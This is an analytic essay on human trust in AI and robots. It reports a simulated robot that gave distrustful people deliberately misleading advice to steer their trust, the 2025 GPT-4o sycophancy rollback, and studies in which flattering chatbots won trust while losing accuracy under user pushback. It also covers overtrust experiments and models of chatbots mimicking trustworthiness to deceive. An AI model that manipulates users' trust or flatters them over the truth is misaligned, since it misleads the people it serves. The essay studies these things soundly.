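Under the disuse assumption, people ignore a robot they distrust, so the robot gives honest advice because a person who ignores it is no use to it. Under the reverse-psychology assumption, distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot advises, so a robot rewarded only for the task gives honest advice to people who trust it and bad advice to people who don't. If it estimates that the site is dangerous, it tells the distrustful person to leave the gear off, and they put it on. They discover that the advice was wrong and trust the robot even less, which makes them more likely to do the opposite next time. Someone who reliably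 does the opposite is nearly as useful to this robot as someone who reliably obeys. When trust is close to the midpoint, the robot slightly favours losing it, because failures change trust faster than successes do.

Nobody programmed the robot to mislead people. The behaviour came out of the calculation, and philosophers disagree about whether unintended steering of this kind counts as manipulation, although Guo and colleagues use the word. To prevent it, they added a bonus to the reward:

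reward at site k = task reward + λ(k), if the recommendation turns out to be right

The bonus, λ(k), shrinks from about 30 at the first site to almost nothing at the last. For comparison, the possible costs at a single site range from 6 to 110. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations as long as it had several sites left. At the final site it still misled people who distrusted it, because it had almost nothing to gain from their trust.

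The bonus barely lowered the team's score when people started out fairly trusting. With accurate sensors and initial trust of 0.67, the average score fell from −798 to −801. With initial trust of 0.33, it fell further, from −768 to −833, but trust ended at 0.35 instead of 0.22.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether people really do the opposite of what a distrusted robot tells them. Guo and colleagues took that idea from research on how people treat each other, and their simulation had no human participants. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that a robot with no goal concerning trust will not influence trust. Under the remedy, the robot earned its bonus only when its advice matched what was actually at the site, so it could not earn the bonus just by being pleasant.

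### How training on approval rewards agreement

Chatbot developers often can't check answers so easily, and some use user approval as a substitute. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the usual process. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users like the answer. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, this last kind of signal rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when that isn't warranted. It can develop even if no one gives the model an estimate of the user's trust.

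On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and the update went wrong because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

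The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and several other changes had looked good separately but had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. This is the company's own account, and it does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

Like the training, OpenAI's testing before release did not account for sycophancy. The update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the other test results were good.

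### Do flattering answers raise trust?

Users in OpenAI's trial liked the update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement also raises trust. They first showed that sycophancy was common. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had decided the poster was in the wrong, and sided with the poster 51% of the time.

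A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports three experiments with people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Participants who talked to the agreeable version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the model's competence and reliability 8% higher and its morality and integrity 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as the other one.

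The weakness of this experiment is that it compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user as morally in the wrong, not with a neutral one. Some or all of the gap could come from people marking down the second chatbot for its criticism rather than rewarding the first for its flattery.

The longest study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some were in a control group with no chatbot, while the others discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides. People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral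 one. This small effect appeared early and lasted throughout the study.

Feeling understood statistically accounted for more than half of the effect. That feeling grew over time, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. People who used the sycophantic chatbot also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with others.

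In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So some people can tell agreeable company from good advice. The majority's preference seems to reflect an expectation of goodwill more than confidence in the chatbot's performance.

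Making a model more sycophantic doesn't always make people trust it more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default and found it less respectful and satisfying, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default.

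One explanation is that the default version was already agreeable enough. On one test, it took the user's side 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could also have missed a modest benefit from extra flattery. Even so, their results support the suspicion that disagreement reduces trust more than extra praise increases it.

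Tone also affects trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a chatbot that adapted its opinions to the user's gained trust when its tone was neutral. When it also kept complimenting the user, its agreement seemed less authentic and lowered trust. Quiet agreement may therefore be harder to notice than open flattery, which users spotted in GPT-4o within days.

None of these experiments measured how often people chose to return. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people intended to return, and Ibrahim and colleagues set the schedule themselves. The evidence on return visits is therefore weaker than the evidence on trust, though people's preference for agreement when given a direct choice is consistent with it.

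Sycophancy can make a model much less accurate. In a separate test by Naveed and Fain, a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet participants did not trust the strongly sycophantic version significantly less than the default. They had talked to it about plastic bans and noisy neighbours, which gave them few chances to notice factual errors.

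## What goes wrong when people trust a machine too much or too little

The harm caused by misplaced trust depends partly on what people use the machine for. Alan Wagner, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard take this into account in their definition of overtrust, which Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) quote in *The Development of Overtrust*. By this definition, a person overtrusts a robot when they underestimate how much they would lose if it failed, the chance that it will fail, or both.

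A driver might know how often her car's assisted steering fails and still overtrust it, because she expects a failure to cause nothing worse than a scraped bumper. Another driver might know that a failure could kill him but believe that the system never misses an obstacle. Lee and See's graph of trust against capability shows only the second mistake. The harm a failure causes depends on the task as well as the machine, so the same trust in a machine can be sensible for one task and reckless for another.

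### A worked example

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients with the help of a diagnostic program. Ninety have common illnesses, which the program identifies correctly 90% of the time. Ten have rare illnesses, which it gets right only 30% of the time. The doctor alone is right 70% of the time with either kind. A mistake about a common illness costs 1 unit, and a mistake about a rare one costs 20. (The numbers are invented.)

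| When the doctor follows the program | Correct, common | Correct, rare | Total correct | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 81 | 3 | 84 | 9 + 7 × 20 = 149 |
| Never | 63 | 7 | 70 | 27 + 3 × 20 = 87 |
| Only for common illnesses | 81 | 7 | 88 | 9 + 3 × 20 = 69 |

If all mistakes are equally harmful, a doctor who always follows the program does much better than one who ignores it. Ignoring it becomes better when a mistake about a rare illness is more than 4.5 times as harmful as a mistake about a common one.

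This example illustrates both parts of the definition. A doctor who assumes that the program is 90% accurate for everyone underestimates the chance of failure. A doctor who can't tell the two kinds of patient apart is right to estimate its accuracy at 84%, the average, but she will still choose badly if she only counts correct answers.

The best policy requires the doctor to recognise a rare illness before she knows the diagnosis, which may be the hardest part of her job. Experience might not help much at first, because she has about a one in three chance of seeing no rare illness among her first ten patients. If that happens, the program will look better than it is.

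Ullrich and colleagues studied how a machine's good record leads people to stop checking on it. They asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week trip. Each day, participants chose between a safari, where they couldn't phone anyone, and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the cat and call for help if necessary. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week and then failed three days in a row. The cat died if the participant had gone on safari on those days.

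Trust rose quickly as the robot's successes accumulated, and people checked on it less often. Demonstrations of its skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary effect. Three perfect weeks were weak grounds for giving up the checks when the cat's life was at stake, because a robot that fails on one day in ten would still have about an 11% chance of getting through three weeks without a fault. Still, participants weren't obviously wrong to think that a failure was unlikely. The cat was also imaginary, and people might drive to the village more often to protect their own.

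### Following a robot in a fire

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot in an emergency (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Each of the 26 participants first followed it to a meeting room to fill in a survey and read an article. The robot took an efficient route for 13 of them and a roundabout one for the other 13. The university's account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, mentions a detour into the wrong room and two full circles.

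While the participants were in the room, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Nobody had told the participants to expect an emergency. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now glowing with red lights, pointing to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving by the marked door they had come in through.

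They had some reason to do this. There was smoke in the hallway they had come through, and the robot was pointing to another way out. Its clumsy trip to a meeting room was also weak evidence about whether it could locate an exit.

People's trust in the robot was harder to excuse in some smaller follow-up experiments. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. In another, the robot directed six people to a dark room blocked by furniture during the fire itself. Robinette says in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that, of 42 volunteers overall, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so the other 16 must have split 11, 2 and 3. Most of those 16 still didn't use the door they knew, but the groups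 were too small to show how much any particular fault matters.

Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, notes that people usually leave a building by the door they entered, so the robot probably changed what they did. He also reports that few participants noticed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot. But the experiment had no group that met a human guide or a large illuminated arrow, and people might have followed those just as readily.

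Researchers later found similar behaviour with a robot that had no reported history of mistakes. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) exposed 112 unsuspecting people to a smoke alarm, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it.

Robots don't always have as much influence as the figure of 26 out of 26 suggests. In an evacuation experiment by Boukas and colleagues, only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot, according to Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021). Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested the effect of explanations in a simulated emergency with an animated crowd. When the robot's directions differed from the crowd's movement, people were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions (*Exploring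 the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, 2020).

### Orange juice in the plant pot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) at the University of Hertfordshire tested a home companion robot that made strange requests. The robot asked 40 participants to pour orange juice into a plant pot, throw away a pile of unopened letters and log into a password-protected laptop (University of Hertfordshire, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*). It worked correctly for some participants and was visibly faulty for others.

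The faults lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but seemed to make little difference to whether they did as it asked. The university reported a compliance rate of 89.4%, presumably a share of requests, since no whole number of participants out of 40 gives that figure. Someone who thinks less of a robot may still go along with it out of politeness or curiosity, which is one reason to measure both attitudes and behaviour.

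The university's announcement concluded that most people will "blindly follow" a robot. That goes too far. Salem and colleagues found that willingness to comply depended significantly on the kind of task, for example on whether its effects could be undone. Participants who responded to that difference were presumably giving some thought to the consequences. (A thief would be more interested in the laptop than in the orange juice.)

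### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated technology when it conflicts with other information. Participants imagined they were directing armed drones. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

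The robot couldn't actually see the photographs. It agreed or disagreed at random, half of the time each.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

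Random advice did so much damage because there were only two possible answers. A robot that disagreed was right only if the participant was wrong, which happened in about three cases out of ten. In the second experiment, people did worse after a disagreement than if they had tossed a coin.

Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. The researchers had made the task hard enough to leave people unsure, and average confidence in the first answers was only about 55%. Participants never learned whether they had been right. The robot had also told them, falsely, that its programming let it process such images, although it added that it could make mistakes. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's skill at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. It was reasonable to change an uncertain answer if they thought the robot was more skilled, but they had too little evidence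 to rate its skill so highly. Without a human adviser for comparison, we can't tell whether they deferred more to the robot than they would have to a confident stranger.

The robot's body made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than its projection on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when an expressive humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a box with cameras disagreed by text. The earlier meta-analyses also found small effects of appearance. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a human shape might matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions.

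### Did participants assume they were safe?

A participant who is sure that no university would let her burn takes no risk by following a robot into a dark room. Lee and See define trust as involving vulnerability, so by their definition she isn't trusting the robot. The same is true of a participant who assumes that the researchers have a spare plant, or who knows that the civilian deaths on the screen aren't real.

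This objection has some support. According to Wagner, participants in the fire experiment rated it low for realism, although they did report a noticeable change in confusion. They may have followed the robot simply because they thought the study required it.

An experiment with a virtual maze seems at first to answer the objection. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) let people choose whether to use a robot guide in one maze and then again in another. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. Self-reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance, and people's reports closely matched their choices (a correlation of 0.745). These participants were at home and in no danger, yet they lost trust in a faulty robot, so feeling safe isn't enough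 to make people follow one.

But the contrast can also support the objection. One version of the maze paid a bonus for a quick exit, so people stood to lose money by using a bad robot, whereas they lost nothing by using one in a fake fire. Ullrich and colleagues suggest instead that real danger makes people more likely to hand responsibility to a robot, partly so that they can share the blame if things go badly. Nobody has yet properly separated these explanations. Wagner himself warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will show how people react to a real emergency. People might follow a robot less readily than they did in the laboratory, or more readily, since frightened people may be more pliable than calm ones.

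The objection is weaker against the drone experiments. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers, which suggests that they trusted its competence and weren't just playing along. They were also less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they cared about the outcome even though it was imaginary.

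In pilot tests for the maze study, the researchers had to drop several kinds of robot failure because participants didn't recognise them. When the robot searched everywhere except the place where the exit was, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. They hadn't noticed the failure, so they weren't choosing to forgive it, and more realism wouldn't solve that problem.

People have overtrusted machines not only in experiments but also when the danger was real. Ullrich and colleagues describe drivers who filmed themselves playing games or sleeping while Tesla's Autopilot steered, although the system required them to stay ready to take over. One driver in China who hit a parked car said he had believed he was buying a self-driving car. We can't estimate how common overtrust is from such cases, because drivers who pay attention don't make the news.

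### Refusing good help

Undertrust is harder to see than overtrust. Investigators can study a crash caused by overtrust, but when a diagnostic program goes unused, nobody reports the diagnoses it would have got right. Evacuation is another example. Wagner notes that after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A robot that could persuade people to leave might save many lives, but a designer who worried only about overtrust would have no reason to build it.

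Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system's accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes the term to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015. The same person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, for example by ignoring a good system at work and believing a bad one at home.

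Researchers can measure both errors in one experiment by asking people for an answer before they receive advice and another afterward. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes.

| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the answer | Person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

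If a person and an AI agree from the start, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI, because they might have ignored its advice completely. So a high rate of agreement with a machine is poor evidence of trust in it. An override is easier to interpret, since someone who rejects advice can't be relying on it.

In a November 2026 study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people did worse than if they had always followed the AI, because they often rejected correct advice. The AI, which drew on more than one kind of data, was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. As a result, they made the right choice about the advice only about 64% of the time, 11 points below the AI's own accuracy.

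They rejected about 28% of the AI's correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice, so they had some ability to spot errors. But correct advice was three times as common, so they still rejected more correct advice than incorrect advice. Sceptical users of a fairly good system face this problem all the time, and it gets worse as the system improves.

Participants who saw only the AI's overall advice handled it correctly in 61.8% of trials, compared with 66.9% for those who also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of data. The extra information helped because it led people to follow the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. It didn't make them any better at telling good advice from bad, so it would presumably have hurt them if the AI had usually been wrong.

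Whether these people trusted the AI too little also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every AI mistake they caught, they made about 2.1 of their own by rejecting good advice. Their caution would have been justified if following bad advice did more than 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. The doctor in the worked example is in that position, and so are many people whose scepticism looks irrational when a researcher counts only correct answers.

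### Reliance on language models

A chatbot's bad advice reads as well as its good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which reliance is appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Several experiments suggest that chatbots make this harder.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews studies of people relying too much on AI. Si and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answers were wrong. The same year, Kim and colleagues found that people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse on medical questions. Mayerhofer and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who relied mainly on chatbots were confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of these people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers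 "sounded reasonable".

The same review cites two studies from 2025 in which people using language models were about as accurate on average as people using web search. The two sets of findings are compatible because a chatbot can help with most questions and mislead people badly on a few, leaving the average unchanged, much as the diagnostic program's 84% hid its failures with rare illnesses.

People also rely too little on language models, and in at least one recent study they did so more often than they relied too much. Teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) answered questions with the help of two AI systems. By the study's measures, they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Strong teams tended to rely on the AI too little, weak teams tended to rely on it too much, and middling teams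 had the best balance.

The errors were much more common when an AI supported a wrong answer. If one system confirmed a team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When both systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. In the first case, people undertrust one machine and overtrust the other at once. They seem to favor whichever one agrees with them, the same preference that makes sycophantic chatbots popular.

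Overreliance on chatbots can be hard to measure. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers asked people to list uses for a paperclip and offered them twenty suggestions from an AI assistant, ten of them supposedly impossible. Participants expected ten cents for each valid use and another $2 if all twenty were plausible, so they had a reason to check. The researchers measured overreliance by counting the impossible uses people submitted. Slicing bread and extending a wifi signal are clear enough examples, but the list also includes picking a deadbolt lock and weighing down paper, and someone who accepted those might have been using their own judgment.

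Most of the studies in the review tested chatbots that are several generations old, and current models make fewer mistakes. The effect on overtrust depends on which mistakes disappear. In the worked example, if the program's accuracy on common illnesses rises from 90% to 99%, the cost of always following it falls only from 149 to about 141, but the doctor sees far fewer errors and has less reason to keep checking. If instead its accuracy on rare illnesses rises from 30% to 85%, the cost falls to 39. If the doctor still insisted on diagnosing the rare cases alone, the cost would be 69, and her undertrust would harm her patients.

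## Why trust that is easily won attracts exploitation

Fraudsters adapt to how people decide what to trust, whereas the diagnostic program in the worked example makes the same mistakes whether or not the doctor checks its answers. If most people trust any machine with a kind manner, anyone who wants their money or secrets has a reason to build one, and the less people check, the better this works.

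### Hidden qualities and visible signs

In *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* (2005), Beckert summarises Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta's theory of why some signs of trustworthiness are easier to fake than others. They use *krypta* for the qualities that make someone trustworthy, such as honesty, and *manifesta* for the visible signs, such as clothes, body language or a company logo. Nobody can see honesty directly, so even an honest person has to display signs of it, and a dishonest person can display the same ones.

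In their theory, a sign is safe from mimics only if trustworthy people can afford to display it and opportunists can't. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who applied it to diplomas. A diploma tells an employer something about a worker's ability only if good workers can earn one more easily than bad workers. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, express the condition for a reliable sign as an inequality, which in words is:

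honest party's gain from being trusted > cost of the sign > cheat's gain from being trusted

Suppose an honest car dealer expects to earn $2,000 from a customer who keeps coming back, while a cheat can make $800 by selling one bad car. Customers can tell the two apart by a $1,000 sign, because only the honest dealer would earn back what it cost. A $100 suit doesn't help them, since the cheat would still profit after buying one. A three-year guarantee works even better than the sign because it costs more to dealers whose cars break down.

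A chatbot's friendly manner fails this test because a cheat can add it as cheaply as an honest company can. Sometimes no sign can pass the test. If the cheat could make $5,000 from one sale, he could afford any sign that was worthwhile for the honest dealer. Beckert notes the economist Partha Dasgupta's similar point that dishonest people may invest more in looking trustworthy than honest people do.

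A company's wish to keep its customers protects them to some extent, but less than it seems to. Przepiorka and Diekmann assume that a relationship ends once one side abuses the other's trust, so a business that values repeat custom has a reason not to abuse it. But a customer who doesn't notice the abuse will stay. A companion app could steer someone towards overpriced products for years, and its maker would profit from both the long relationship and the steering.

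Mimicry can deceive without anyone intending it to. *Deception as mimicry* treats deception as a kind of mimicry that occurs across the natural world, perhaps even in plants and bacteria. Similarly, a chatbot trained on users' ratings could come to sound caring even if nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone.

### How many mimics will there be?

A sign that is easy to fake can still be useful. If few people fake it, most of those who display it are honest, and it makes sense to trust them all. The number of mimics depends partly on how often people check. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) models mimicry as a game like poker, in which the mimics are bluffing. The model was meant for cases such as teenagers with fake IDs, but the reasoning also applies to software.

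Someone meets a stranger who displays the sign and can either trust them or check first. A check costs d. Trusting a mimic costs l, and a mimic passes a check with probability p. If a share q of those who display the sign are mimics, an average check prevents a loss of q × l × (1 − p). Checking is therefore worthwhile when q is greater than

q* = d / (l × (1 − p))

Suppose a person loses 2 units by making a check and 100 by trusting a mimic. If checks catch half of all mimics (p = 0.5), checking is worthwhile once more than 4% of those displaying the sign are mimics. If checks catch only one mimic in ten (p = 0.9), the share must exceed 20%. People with poor methods of checking can therefore be right not to check, even when nearly a fifth of the parties they deal with are mimics.

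Suppose 2,000 friendly chatbots give financial advice (all the numbers here are invented). The makers of 1,800 are honest, and the makers of the other 200 would cheat users if it were profitable. A successful deception earns a cheat 10. Displaying the friendly manner costs cheats between 0 and 20, spread evenly, until new software halves those costs. Fearon's equations then give the following results.

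| Share of mimics that checks catch | Penalty for a caught mimic | Sign costs 0 to 20 | Sign costs 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 mimics; nobody checks | 200 mimics; nobody checks |
| 50% | 10 | 75 mimics; users check 25% of the time | 75 mimics; users check 62.5% of the time |
| 50% | 0 | 75 mimics; users check 50% of the time | 100 mimics; users always check |

When nobody checks, every potential cheat who can display the sign for less than 10 becomes a mimic. Halving the costs doubles the number of mimics, bringing them to 10% of the chatbots, which is still below the 20% at which checking would be worthwhile.

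When users check some of the time, the number of mimics stays at 75, or 4% of the chatbots on offer. Users would check more often if there were more mimics, which would drive some away, and less often if there were fewer, which would attract more. The cheaper sign doesn't add any mimics in the long run, but users have to check more than twice as often to keep the number at 75. The share of mimics depends only on the cost of a check, its accuracy and the loss from missing a mimic. Fearon's most surprising result is that the share doesn't depend on how much the mimics want to succeed.

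If users already check every time, they can't check more when a sign of trustworthiness becomes cheaper. If there is no penalty for getting caught, a cheat with a 50% chance of earning 10 will try whenever the sign costs less than 5, so cheaper signs again attract more mimics.

These numbers apply after everybody has adjusted. Suppose the penalty is 10 and users keep checking 25% of the time out of habit after the sign becomes cheaper. For a while, 150 makers will find it worthwhile to cheat, twice as many as before. Anderlini and Terlizzese (2017) argue in *Equilibrium trust* that a trusting person who is cheated too often should trust less until her beliefs are correct. But she first has to discover that someone cheated her.

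Fearon points out that a successful mimic usually leaves no trace, so people may overestimate how well they spot mimics. A bank can partly avoid this problem by recording how often its checks catch a mimic. At the costs in the example, more checks are worthwhile if over 2% of its checks catch one, however many other mimics get through. Someone who checks a chatbot twice a year can't collect that sort of evidence.

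An institution can also commit to checking everyone, as airport security does. In the example with the penalty of 10 and checks that catch half of mimics, this would leave mimics with no reason to try, and a user's average loss per encounter, including the loss from checking, would fall from 4 to 2. Individual users can't achieve this because once the mimics had gone, each user would gain 2 by skipping the check, and the mimics would return.

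### Why people rarely check

The people in Fearon's model consider checking, but real people usually don't, according to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. They believe what others tell them, and the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them unless something triggers suspicion. For example, participants in experiments almost never suspect research assistants who pose as fellow participants (Levine, 2021, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*).

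Levine thinks this default is mostly good, because most people are honest most of the time. In Fearon's model, too, trusting without checking makes sense when mimics are rare, because checking then prevents too little loss to be worthwhile. The default is dangerous when mimics become common but nothing triggers suspicion. If the chatbot users never checked, all 200 dishonest makers would cheat them once the sign became cheap, even if good checks were available.

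Suspicion helps only if people then look at the right things. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of more than 200 studies, in which people without special training judged 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so about 53% of lies went undetected, close to the p of 0.5 in the example.

But those people also disbelieved 39% of the true statements, whereas in Fearon's model checking never mistakes an honest party for a dishonest one. False alarms make checking less attractive. If users made errors at these rates and lost 5 by wrongly rejecting an honest chatbot, checking would be worthwhile only when more than about 8% of the chatbots were mimics, instead of about 4%.

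Levine argues that behaviour such as looking away is almost useless for telling whether someone is lying. A person's overall manner is also a poor guide, because some liars are smooth and some honest people are awkward. People do much better when they consider whether a claim is plausible, look up facts and think about the speaker's motives. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine applies the theory to AI, beginning with students who used references that AI had made up. A made-up reference can look just like a real one, but searching for the title might expose it in a minute.

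Researchers disagree about how automatic belief is. Street and Kingstone (2016) found that the bias towards believing disappeared when participants could say they were unsure, so people in other experiments may have answered "true" because they had to guess. This weakens the evidence from experiments that force a choice. But forced guessing doesn't explain why participants fail to suspect a research assistant, since nobody has asked them to guess.

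Becoming less trusting in general probably wouldn't help much. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* describes research which found that more trusting people are more inclined to believe statements but no worse at telling truths from lies. Someone who became warier would presumably catch more lies but also reject more truths.

### What AI changes

Fearon wrote in 2013 that technologies like the internet might create new ways to mimic. Conversational AI could change several of the quantities in his model at once, though it is uncertain by how much.

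Easily won trust lowers the cost of deceiving each person. Suppose a con artist spends 40 hours befriending each target, values his time at $15 an hour and succeeds with one target in 20. Each success costs him $12,000 worth of time, so he has to look for people with substantial savings. If a chatbot could do the same work equally well for $1 per target, each success would cost him only $20. He could then profit from approaching almost anyone, including people who had been safe because they had little to steal.

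Chatbots also make patience easy to supply. Someone who listens to a friend's troubles every evening for months gives up a lot of time, and a human con artist can do this with only a few people at once, so long attention used to be fairly good evidence of goodwill. A chatbot can give the same attention to any number of people, so a lonely user learns little about its maker's intentions from its constant availability.

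Personalisation can make checks less accurate. A mass email that gets the recipient's bank wrong gives her a reason to be suspicious. A chatbot that remembers her bank, her sister's name and last week's argument gives her fewer such reasons and can answer many of the questions she might use to test it. If this raised a mimic's chance of passing a check from 50% to 90%, the share of mimics needed to make checking worthwhile would rise from 4% to 20%.

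Scale lets mimics learn faster than their targets. Fearon expects mimics to do especially well in a close group that shares information about who gets caught. Copies of one program could share everything, so a line that worked on one person could be used on a million others the next day, while the targets mostly don't know each other. Fearon also remarks that mimicry can't be much of a problem outside cities and mass societies, because villagers know one another's histories, but people using a new chatbot have no history of it to go on.

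Exploitation need not increase, because AI could also reduce the cost of checking. If software cut the cost of a check from 2 to 0.5 while still catching half of mimics, checking would be worthwhile once mimics passed 1% instead of 4%. The outcome depends on whether checks improve as quickly as mimicry and whether people use them.

People who use software to check claims also have to decide whether to trust that software. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found, in an experiment with 291 American adults, that trust in an automated fact-checker depended on the stereotypes that algorithms are more objective and precise than people and that they lack human judgement. Neither stereotype helps a user judge whether a particular fact-checker is any good.

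### Are people really that easy to fool?

The psychologist Hugo Mercier is among those who think people are much less gullible than this account suggests. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that evolution should have made people vigilant about what others tell them, so that they are not misled too often.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that if listeners believed everything, speakers could deceive them so freely that listening might no longer be worthwhile. They compare conversation to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but also keep watching, mostly without noticing that they do. They also ask how anyone could recognise a reason for suspicion without already being somewhat vigilant, which is a good objection to the idea that vigilance stays off until something triggers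 it.

They also question some of the evidence for automatic belief. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then told them which were false. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember the false ones as true. But it didn't matter whether a Monishna was a star. When Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

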